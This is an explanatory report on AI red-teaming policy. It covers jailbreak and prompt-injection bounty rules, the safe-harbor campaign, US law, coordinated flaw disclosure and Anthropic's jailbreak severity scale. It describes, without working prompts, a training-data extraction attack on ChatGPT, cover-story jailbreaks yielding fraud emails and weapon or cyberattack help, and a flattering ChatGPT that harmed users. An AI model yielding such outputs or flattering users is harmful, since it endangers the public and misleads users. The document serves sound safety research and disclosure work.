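| OpenAI's safety bounty | $7,500 | Jailbreaks, including those that produce rude language or easily found information |
| Google's AI bounty | $20,000 | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues |
| Microsoft's Copilot bounty | $30,000 | Problems with the content of answers, leaks of the model's standing instructions, and prompt injections that affect only the attacker |

Google thinks a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with content, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It does pay for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which cover an older programme, accept hidden prompt injections that do either, but exclude jailbreaks and false answers in a user's own session. So the newer programme, which excludes prompt injections,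 may mainly be excluding those that don't harm anyone else.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also excludes cases where the model pretends to run code. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, so someone who jailbreaks the underlying model may get nothing from either company's public bounty. In February and March 2026, Microsoft ran a separate bounty on the office version of Copilot for participants in one hacking event. It excluded inaccurate or offensive answers.

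These rules mostly reward flaws that let an attacker harm another user or the company. Someone who noticed a chatbot flattering its users, or giving unsafe answers in Yoruba, would probably earn nothing from Google or Microsoft. OpenAI might pay, because it considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Flattery would be hard to fit into that exception, since correcting it may require retraining the model.

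Companies still accept many of these reports but don't pay for them. Google has a reporting tool inside its products, Microsoft has a category called "AI derived harm", and Anthropic, whose security bounty also excludes jailbreaks and false answers, provides an email address. These channels suit users who happen to notice a problem, but they give professionals little reason to spend weeks looking for one.

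Companies also disagree about who is responsible for an attack, so OpenAI might reward one that GitHub would consider the user's responsibility. OpenAI pays for prompt injections that reliably hijack a user's agent and cause it to do harm. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, generally rejects reports in which a user gives an AI tool a malicious document, because the user chose to trust the document (*Raising the bar*).

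### What other testers stand to gain

Academics usually need results they can publish, and a careful test that finds nothing is harder to publish than a new attack that breaks twelve defences, like the one by Nasr and colleagues. This encourages academics to look for general methods that interest other researchers, and to choose models or defences they are free to write about. Checking one product every month is useful to its developer but may produce only one paper. A bounty that forbids publication suits an academic career poorly, even if the prize is large.

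Amateurs can gain a reputation by publicizing flaws early. Pliny the Liberator's screenshots of Fable 5 quickly drew public attention to a possible flaw, but people notice a striking screenshot before anyone has checked it. People who seek attention also have more reason to attack a famous new model than an old one that millions still use.

In-house testers have steadier pay, but their findings can delay a launch that colleagues have planned for months. A vague concern is especially easy to overrule, as happened with the flattering version of ChatGPT. Staff can also benefit from finding a serious flaw, particularly if their managers reward it and can postpone a release.

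A test that finds nothing can help a company justify a launch and reassure customers or regulators. The company also chooses the questions, the pass mark and often what to publish. If five of ten private tests produced jailbreaks and the company published only the other five, its public record would look perfect. OpenAI's announcements don't show this kind of selective publishing, since they omit both failed and successful jailbreak attempts.

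Companies also have strong reasons to want to find real flaws. They would rather have a bounty hunter report a jailbreak than have a criminal use it, and Anthropic has used successful attacks to improve its filters. A higher reward makes a successful attack more likely and means the company pays more for it, so OpenAI's decision to double its reward is some evidence that it wants people to succeed.

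### AI-written reports and GitHub's new rules

Running a bounty programme costs more than the rewards, because someone has to check every report. AI has made it much easier to write a plausible report without finding a real flaw. If a programme receives 100 reports, 20 of which describe real flaws, and each report takes an hour to check, it spends five hours per real flaw. If AI tools raise the totals to 1,000 reports and 30 real flaws, the checking time rises to about 33 hours per real flaw, even though people are finding more flaws.

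GitHub has seen a sharp increase in weak reports, including attacks that work only in theory, and says some other companies have closed their programmes. It welcomes the use of AI as long as people verify the results. It now expects a working demonstration of each attack, and gives merchandise instead of money for findings that lead to a fix but pose no significant risk.

In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) lists the rewards for reports submitted on or after 27 July.

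| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To qualify for the higher rewards, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity ones. People without a good enough record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports while they build one. The cap limits how much time any one newcomer can waste, but it also discourages honest beginners from reporting findings they aren't sure about. A newcomer who finds a critical flaw receives $10,000, a third of what an established researcher would get.

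OpenAI's November changes also included a bonus for high-quality reports and, for experienced people, a five-tier loyalty scheme that pays larger bonuses at the higher tiers. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close AI-written reports of security flaws that turn out to be false or purely theoretical.

Jailbreak bounties may handle large numbers of submissions more easily than security bounties, because software can send each submitted prompt to the model and grade the answers. But an AI that writes thousands of submissions could exploit weaknesses in the grading, as Anthropic's bounty hunters did, so a person would still have to check any answer that seemed to win.

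## The campaign for a safe harbor for independent researchers

Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the rules of its security bounty, but that bounty excludes jailbreaks. Someone who looks for jailbreaks without an invitation usually has to break the developer's terms of service, because the terms forbid asking a chatbot for malware or weapons advice, and an outsider has to ask in order to find out whether it would help. The developer can then close the tester's account or sue.

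In March 2024, 23 specialists in AI, security and law asked developers to offer good-faith testers a safe harbor from lawsuits and account bans (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, 2024).

### Account bans and legal threats

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. Readers therefore can't judge how common the suspensions were or whether the companies had good reasons for them.

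The best-documented case concerns Midjourney's image generator. The artist Reid Southen, one of the proposal's authors, tested it and reported with Gary Marcus that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen twice and changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against users who try to violate intellectual property rights. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

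The risk of a ban can also limit a study. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), researchers who tested jailbreaks on several chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment and ran a smaller test on it instead. They did this partly because Ernie was built for Chinese rather than English, and partly because repeated failed jailbreaks got their accounts suspended. They did not report any trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

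Lawsuits are a more distant threat. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the researchers behind the proposal note that OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to build its copyright case against the company. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit, though, and Longpre and colleagues give no example of an AI developer suing a safety researcher.

Fear of reprisals may still affect what people study. In informal discussions, researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they might choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that some also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

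The companies' policies gave them little reassurance. Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers in early 2024.

| Company | Protection for research on a model's behaviour | Evidence of an appeals process for bans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Academic safety research, with unclear limits | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows stress tests if testers report harmful answers, but makes no explicit legal promise | No |
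| Anthropic | None; covered only security research | No |
| Meta | None; covered only security and privacy flaws | No |
| Google | None | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

Anthropic and Meta also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI had added its protection for academic safety research only weeks earlier, after reading a draft of the proposal.

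### A legal promise and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues divide the safe harbor into protection from lawsuits and protection from account suspension, because a promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher who has lost an account.

Under the legal promise, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised use of its computers and waive the terms that forbid such research. The developer would also give up any claim that the researcher had illegally bypassed protections on copyrighted material. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith. The developer could not be the only judge of good faith, so a researcher could defend the work in court.

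Under the technical promise, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It could not restrict a project on the grounds that the results might be against its interests. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell researchers from people with bad intentions.

One proposal is to have universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them access keys. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who wanted data from Meta's social networks.

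The other option is to review account bans after they happen. Researchers would first register their names, institution, sensitive topics and timetable. If the developer's systems flagged an account, staff would compare its activity with the registered plan. A researcher who still lost the account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within about 30 days.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could test only systems the developer had listed, and could not disrupt the service or harm its users. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

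### A student who asks for weapons advice

Suppose a graduate student is testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb. She writes 200 questions, each with a different cover story. Under ordinary terms of service, the developer might ban her after 30, and she would also lose the account she uses for the rest of her thesis.

With only the legal promise, the developer could not sue her but could still ban her. The table shows what would happen if it had made both promises.

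| What the student does | Protection from a lawsuit by the developer | Protection from a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Registers the study, asks the questions and reports the results | Yes | Yes, though she may have to appeal |
| Does the same without registering | Yes | Probably not |
| Publishes a working jailbreak on the day she finds it | No | No |
| Finds another user's chats and keeps copies | No | No |

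A developer's safe harbor promises wouldn't bind anyone else. If a researcher tested a shop's chatbot that runs on the developer's model, the shop could still ban or sue her. The developer also couldn't protect her from prosecution. Asking a model for certain material can be a crime in some places, even for research, and Longpre and colleagues think this is a particular risk with image and video generators. They want governments to deal with criminal liability separately.

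An amateur would have a harder time than the student. Longpre and colleagues want more people to take part in testing, but in the review process they sketch, the developer checks, among other things, whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised institution. Pliny the Liberator might therefore get the legal promise but not the protection from bans.

Registration could also spoil a test of the developer's account bans if it exempts the student from them. Reviewing bans afterwards avoids this problem because the developer can suspend her as it would anyone else and restore her account later.

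### What American law says

One of the two American laws that worry researchers most is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Many violations are also crimes. It is unclear how the law applies to someone who uses a valid account to trick a chatbot.

The other is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. A chatbot runs on software that may be copyrighted, so researchers feared that a jailbreak might count as bypassing such a measure.

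In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue.

Existing protections for security research may also leave out much AI research. A jailbreak that produces malware somewhat resembles a security flaw, but a chatbot that stereotypes people may not. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the protections may not cover tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxic language, because these are not necessarily security work.

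### The petition that failed usefully

Every three years, the Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one for research on bias in generative AI. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, supported a broader version that would also cover other harmful outputs. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote in favour of protecting AI research. Groups representing copyright owners and the makers of DVD protection systems opposed the exemption as too broad.

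The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, mainly because researchers probably didn't need it. It considered three things that they do.

The first was opening a new account after a ban. The researcher still logs in with a valid password, and most district courts have held that using valid login details isn't circumvention, even without permission. The second was getting around limits on how many requests a user can send. Researchers often do this by waiting longer between requests, which is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it.

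The third was jailbreaking, which the office thought was unlikely to fall under Section 1201. It reasoned that a digital lock requires something like a password before it opens, while a chatbot's safeguards let through an almost endless variety of prompts without one. The system also processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

The office also found that an exemption would not solve the researchers' main problem, which is that developers control their own services and can ban people regardless of copyright law. It thought an exemption could even do harm by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

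The Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on the office's recommendations, effective 28 October. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which had worked with the Hacking Policy Council on the issue, welcomed the reasoning because researchers can now cite it if a company threatens them under Section 1201. But the reasoning is an agency's interpretation based on the evidence it received, and a court could disagree. Another government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, already disagreed on one point. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention. The decision also did not address the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the companies' terms of service.

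Petitions for new exemptions in the next round were due by 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has grouped them into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. The office plans to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should continue until 2030.

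### Protection in 2026

In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. The most concrete step since then came on 20 January 2026, when HackerOne (2026) introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt.

A company that adopts HackerOne's safe harbor text promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party sues them. The text covers attempts to bypass safeguards and other research on a model's behaviour, which ordinary security policies often leave out. HackerOne also says that a company can't decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw the protection after the research is done. On these points, the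 text closely follows the 2024 proposal.

HackerOne's safe harbor offers weaker protection against account bans. Its exemptions from the terms of service might prevent some bans, but HackerOne doesn't describe any registration system or independent appeals. The safe harbor applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and adopting it doesn't add any systems to the company's bounty program.

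Adoption is also voluntary. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI research. In its announcement of the AI safe harbor, HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer but didn't name any company that had adopted it.

Around the time of the launch, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* described Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rules. Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability. It limited researchers to the minimum testing needed to prove that the flaw exists. That limit suits someone who has found a way into a database, but not a student measuring how often a jailbreak works, who has to repeat it many times. OpenAI selected outside red-teamers from applicants and assigned their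 projects, and some worked as little as five to ten hours a year.

HackerOne had asked the Justice Department to explain how its 2022 policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", and that industry had to act because the department had given no further guidance. Some of the campaigners had also appealed to Congress. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

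The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to give regulators a description of their adversarial testing, including any done by outsiders. But this requirement doesn't stop a developer from banning an independent tester.

### Objections to a safe harbor

One possible objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This is a good answer for a developer's promise not to sue, because an attacker would probably hide their identity anyway and would gain little from the promise. An account that the developer won't ban is much more useful to an attacker, especially one who can steal a university's access key. Protection from bans therefore needs stricter checks than protection from lawsuits.

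Tests can also produce dangerous information. If the student's jailbreak works, she will have bomb instructions on her laptop, and a confidentiality rule can't change that. Researchers often shorten or remove harmful answers before they publish, but one of the studies submitted to the Copyright Office included four complete answers in an appendix, after a warning. A developer could leave the most dangerous subjects to testers it has vetted, as OpenAI does in its biology bounty, and protect independent research on everything else. But fewer people would then check the safeguards that matter most.

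Vetting people also takes time. Suppose a developer bans 50,000 accounts a month, and 5% of the owners say they were doing research. At half an hour each, the 2,500 appeals would take 1,250 hours, or the time of about eight full-time staff. If only 100 of those people had registered their research beforehand and the developer reviewed only their cases, it would need 50 hours. Registration makes the workload manageable, but honest people who didn't know they had to register would lose their accounts.

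The Copyright Office raised another concern when it considered letting researchers use companies' servers without permission. Running a large model is expensive, so heavy use by researchers could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services. This objection is weaker against a voluntary safe harbor, because a developer could still charge researchers and limit their use.

### Whether protection leads to more findings

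The campaign's central claim is that protected researchers would find more flaws, or more serious ones. No one in this debate has measured this directly. HackerOne says its safe harbor leads to "higher-quality testing and stronger outcomes", but its announcement contains no data, and the company sells the programmes to which the safe harbor applies.

The Copyright Office looked for signs that Section 1201 had discouraged research and found no specific project that anyone had abandoned because of it. It also noted that researchers had published many jailbreak studies on ChatGPT, Claude and other commercial chatbots, apparently without meeting any obstacles. This suggests that researchers can do a good deal of work without a safe harbor.

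It doesn't show that they lose nothing, because people who give up on a project rarely publish a paper about it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their evidence, since they spoke mainly to people who had gone ahead with safety research. The office was also asking about one law, not about bans. The Ernie study is a small but clear example of researchers doing less because they might lose their accounts.

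Social media research offers some indirect evidence that fear of a lawsuit could deter people from testing AI models. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them. However, X's critics may have had more reason to expect a lawsuit than people who test chatbots.

Researchers' choice of models is harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues found that much independent red-teaming used Meta's Llama models, which people can download and test without risking a ban. But downloading a model also gives researchers white-box access, so they might prefer Llama even if every developer offered a safe harbor.

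Researchers could test the effect of OpenAI's policy change in early 2024 by counting the flaws that outsiders reported in its models before and after, and comparing the trend with that for a developer whose policy stayed the same. ChatGPT's growing popularity would complicate the comparison, because more people would have been testing it anyway. HackerOne may be able to run a better test, since its customers can adopt the AI safe harbor at different times. It could check whether reports increase after each company adopts it, but it would have to count confirmed flaws by severity rather than total reports.

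## Reporting, rating and publishing flaws

A researcher who has a safe harbor still has to decide whom to tell about a flaw and when to publish it. The usual practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, the maker fixes the flaw, and the finder publishes after an agreed delay. The delay protects users while the maker works on a fix, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry.

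A flaw in a shared component can affect many companies at once. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases by collecting reports, arranging fixes among the affected companies and then publishing advisories. This prevents any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that AI needs the same system. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for several developers.

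### Why AI flaws fit the system badly

An ordinary software bug usually appears every time someone follows the same steps, but many AI flaws appear only sometimes. If a cover story gets a chatbot to write the fake bank email 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only refusals, and may dismiss the report as false. Checking a fix is also difficult, because the engineer would need 59 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 5%.

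Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix than ordinary software bugs, which a programmer can often correct by changing a few lines of code. An AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter that also blocks harmless requests. Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme partly because, it says, problems with a model's content need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic's experience gives both sides some support. Training its filters on old attacks stopped most of the later ones but also raised false alarms.

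Many flaws work on several companies' models, so telling only one developer leaves the others exposed. Publishing a flaw can also do lasting damage. A description of a software bug is mostly harmless once users have installed the fix, but weapon instructions published in a jailbreak report remain usable after the model is fixed. Developers also cannot repair copies of a public-weight model that people have already downloaded.

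### The training data that ChatGPT gave away

In 2023, a team mostly from Google DeepMind found that ChatGPT could reproduce text from its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, describes an attack that made the chatbot abandon its usual conversational style and produce training data at 150 times its normal rate. The team's summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, includes an example with a real email address and phone number. In the strongest version of the attack, more than 5% of the output consisted of exact copies of training text at least 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

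On 30 August, the researchers told OpenAI about the attack, and they published about three months later, in November. 404 Media reported in *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* that OpenAI had blocked the attack by then, and its reporters tried to repeat it and failed. The researchers thought it was now safe to publish and that the problem needed more attention.

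So far, coordinated disclosure had worked much as it does for software. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that the attack still worked on a version of the model hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. This was one journalist's test, but it shows how a developer can fix its own product while a partner's customers remain exposed.

The fix also addressed the attack but not its cause. Nasr and Carlini's team found that safety training hides memorised text without removing it, so someone might find another way to extract it. In the same study, they extracted training data from open models such as LLaMA and Falcon, where existing techniques were enough. The people whose phone numbers were in the training data had no part in the disclosure process, although they had the most to lose.

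People had used ChatGPT for more than a billion hours before the paper appeared, apparently without anyone noticing the weakness. The researchers wrote that it "should’ve, would’ve, could’ve been found earlier". Ordinary use is unlikely to reveal a flaw that appears only when someone makes a strange request.

### One report for every affected developer

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a flaw disclosure system designed for AI. Researchers would use a standard report, developers would accept reports about safety as well as security, and a central body would pass the reports on. Several of the paper's 34 authors had worked on the safe harbor campaign.

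Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* describes a report that identifies the system, gives the time of the test, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. The report also carries labels to help the recipient decide what to fix first. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should state how often the bad answer appears. For the fake bank email, an engineer who read "5 of 100 attempts" would know not to give up after ten tries.

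Each developer would publish rules of engagement setting out what testers may do, and offer a safe harbor to researchers who followed them. Researchers could submit reports anonymously and stay in touch while the developer worked on a fix. Many companies offer only an email address, which makes this difficult.

The proposed central body, called a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send each report to everyone who could help. That might include the developer, the suppliers of its data, companies that build apps on the model, and government agencies. The center would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

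Handling those requests could be the centre's hardest job. Suppose a jailbreak works on five developers' models, and each developer has a 90% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five finish on time is 59%. If any of them misses the deadline, the centre has to either publish while that developer's customers are exposed or make everyone wait for the slowest company.

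A working version of the reporting form appeared in July 2026. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Developers said that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, version, location and means of access, but most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

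The FLARE-AI reporting form has six required fields and shows further questions only when they are relevant. Its makers, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations might otherwise take a day or more. They want FLARE-AI to send one report to all of them, but at launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Researchers still have to download the report and send it to the others themselves.

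CERT/CC is connected to the system. Its staff will review incoming reports, look for the same weakness in other companies' products and arrange disclosure where needed, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give a flaw a public identification number, as they do for software.

An easier form will also attract more bad reports. If 12 organisations each spend an hour checking the same false report, they waste 12 hours, while a centre that checked it for all of them would waste one. But a centre would also hold working attacks on many companies' models before anyone had fixed the flaws, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

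The bigger uncertainty is whether developers will respond. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. A better reporting form would not remove that fear, though they don't show that it explains this case.

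### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers who do respond still have to decide how serious a flaw is. In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, a company and a government disagreed completely about one jailbreak. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had begun to develop after that dispute. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Anthropic modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws.

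The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. CJS-0 means the jailbreak adds no real danger, and the other four levels are low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Output that existing tools already provide, or that an expert has to sort through |
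| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work | The user needs time and skill with language models to turn it into an attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different kinds of skill. For example, a jailbreak that gave an expert hacker valuable help but took a specialist in language models to operate would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

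If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to find it is. Otherwise, the scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which the scorer may raise but never lower.

The power to raise the level is necessary because adding scores can hide a serious danger. Suppose a jailbreak works only once, but gets the model to reveal an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of companies use. Low scores for breadth and discoverability would pull down the total, although that single answer could cause enormous damage. Anthropic says the level can also be raised if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or if it becomes much worse when combined with another.

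### How Log4Shell loses its severity

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that many companies' software uses. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find Log4Shell at different times.

Anthropic assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model can find the flaw. The jailbreak gives an attacker a way into a huge number of systems whose owners don't know they are vulnerable. Its capability gain is therefore high, and the other three scores count too.

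Suppose someone uses the same kind of jailbreak today and gets the same answer. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The jailbreak drops to CJS-0, even if it is public and takes no skill to use.

The Log4Shell example compares assessments made at different times, so it doesn't break the rule against lowering a score. That rule stops a scorer from marking down the result of a single assessment.

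Scoring by capability gain makes sense for a single answer, but a jailbreak that finds an old flaw may later find an unknown one. A scorer who tests it only on Log4Shell will record a gain of zero and not consider what else it can do. Anthropic's check of Amazon's report on Fable 5 had the same limit, because it covered only flaws that weaker models could also find. To justify a score of zero, a scorer should try the jailbreak on tasks that existing tools can't complete.

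The scale also depends on what counts as an existing tool. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. A developer could argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing if attackers can already get help cheaply from a rival's jailbroken model. Two developers with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model and score their own flaws at zero.

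### Who does the scoring

Anthropic reviews the jailbreaks that researchers report for Fable 5, so it currently judges the severity of flaws in its own product. The ban on lowering a provisional score makes it harder for Anthropic to play down a finding, but the company still chooses the four scores that produce the total.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but think developers have a reason to understate the severity of flaws, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. They want an independent expert to hear appeals. If a developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in published statistics. The developer would keep the final say, but outsiders could see a pattern of low scores.

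Secrecy also affects the score. A jailbreak can score zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it private, but it scores the maximum once it is public. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate risk, but nobody can be sure that someone else hasn't found the jailbreak, and a researcher who acts responsibly may see the finding rated as less urgent.

The scale covers only hacking. Anthropic lists fraud without malware among the subjects outside its hacking filters, so the fake bank email would not normally qualify, though Anthropic says separate filters block some of these subjects. The scale is built around what attackers gain, so it would also be a poor way to rate ChatGPT's flattery, which harmed users without any attacker. It has no obvious place for someone's phone number leaking from training data either.

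The bounty programme 0DIN has proposed a different rating, the *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, which scores a technique across models, topics and scenarios. It therefore measures how widely an attack works more than how much it helps someone who already has other tools.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system similar to CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, and Anthropic belongs to the forum, so the proposal probably grew out of the July draft. A shared scale would make companies' ratings easier to compare, but the ratings would be independent only if someone other than the developer assigned them.

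### Papers, secret reports and open posts

Researchers who find a flaw can publish a paper about it after a delay, report it to a bounty program that forbids publication, or post it online immediately.

| | Who usually learns first | What outsiders can see | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | The developers whom the researchers contact | The method and results, sometimes with details removed | The fix may have missed some products |
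| Secret bounty report | The developer that runs the bounty | Whatever the developer agrees to release | Other developers may remain exposed |
| Open post | Everyone | Whatever the finder posts | Attackers may use it before a fix |

With the ChatGPT paper, the academic route gave OpenAI time to act, let other researchers study the method, and allowed a journalist to discover that the fix was incomplete. But the process took three months and relied on researchers who knew whom to contact. A working method for making a biological weapon would also be too dangerous to publish in the same detail, even after a fix.

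Bounty programs that keep findings secret avoid that danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's bounty terms, which forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's terms are similarly broad. Participants may therefore be unable to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw, and the public can't tell how long a fix took.

Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biological weapons. Its programme for Fable 5 pays nothing, but it requires no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers about what they find, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure after the June dispute rather than the severity of the risk. Hacking knowledge has more defensive uses than instructions for a biological weapon,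 which is a reason to treat the two differently, but not a reason to stop a researcher from warning another developer about a weapons jailbreak.

One proposal is a narrower confidentiality agreement that would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let researchers publish a general account after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. For example, a bounty hunter could report publicly that a jailbreak had worked on three companies' models, and how long each company took to fix it, without explaining how to repeat it.

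Posting a flaw online gets attention quickly and needs no permission, so it suits people who can't get into a private bounty or get a developer to reply. But when Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5's answers in June, Anthropic disputed what they showed, and the public had no independent assessment to settle the dispute. Posting the full method would have made the claim easier to check, but it would also have made it easier for others to misuse the model.

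In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have another technique and said it would stay private for a disclosure period. The claim is unconfirmed. Withholding a technique for a time is closer to coordinated disclosure than posting it immediately would be, but it gives outsiders even less to check.

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published later that month, doesn't settle whether Pliny's technique worked. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood its tests, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say those tests relied on combinations of simple, public techniques, so a private one might still work. They also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so a model can do well on the leaderboard and still be vulnerable to other attacks. If Pliny had given the technique to a body like CERT/CC, its staff could have checked whether it worked without revealing it.

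The right delay before publication also depends on the kind of flaw. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, published in August 2026, normally limits the delay for security flaws in public systems to 60 days after Transluce tells the developer. Transluce may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. It counts the most severe jailbreaks as security flaws, and may withhold details that would mainly help attackers.

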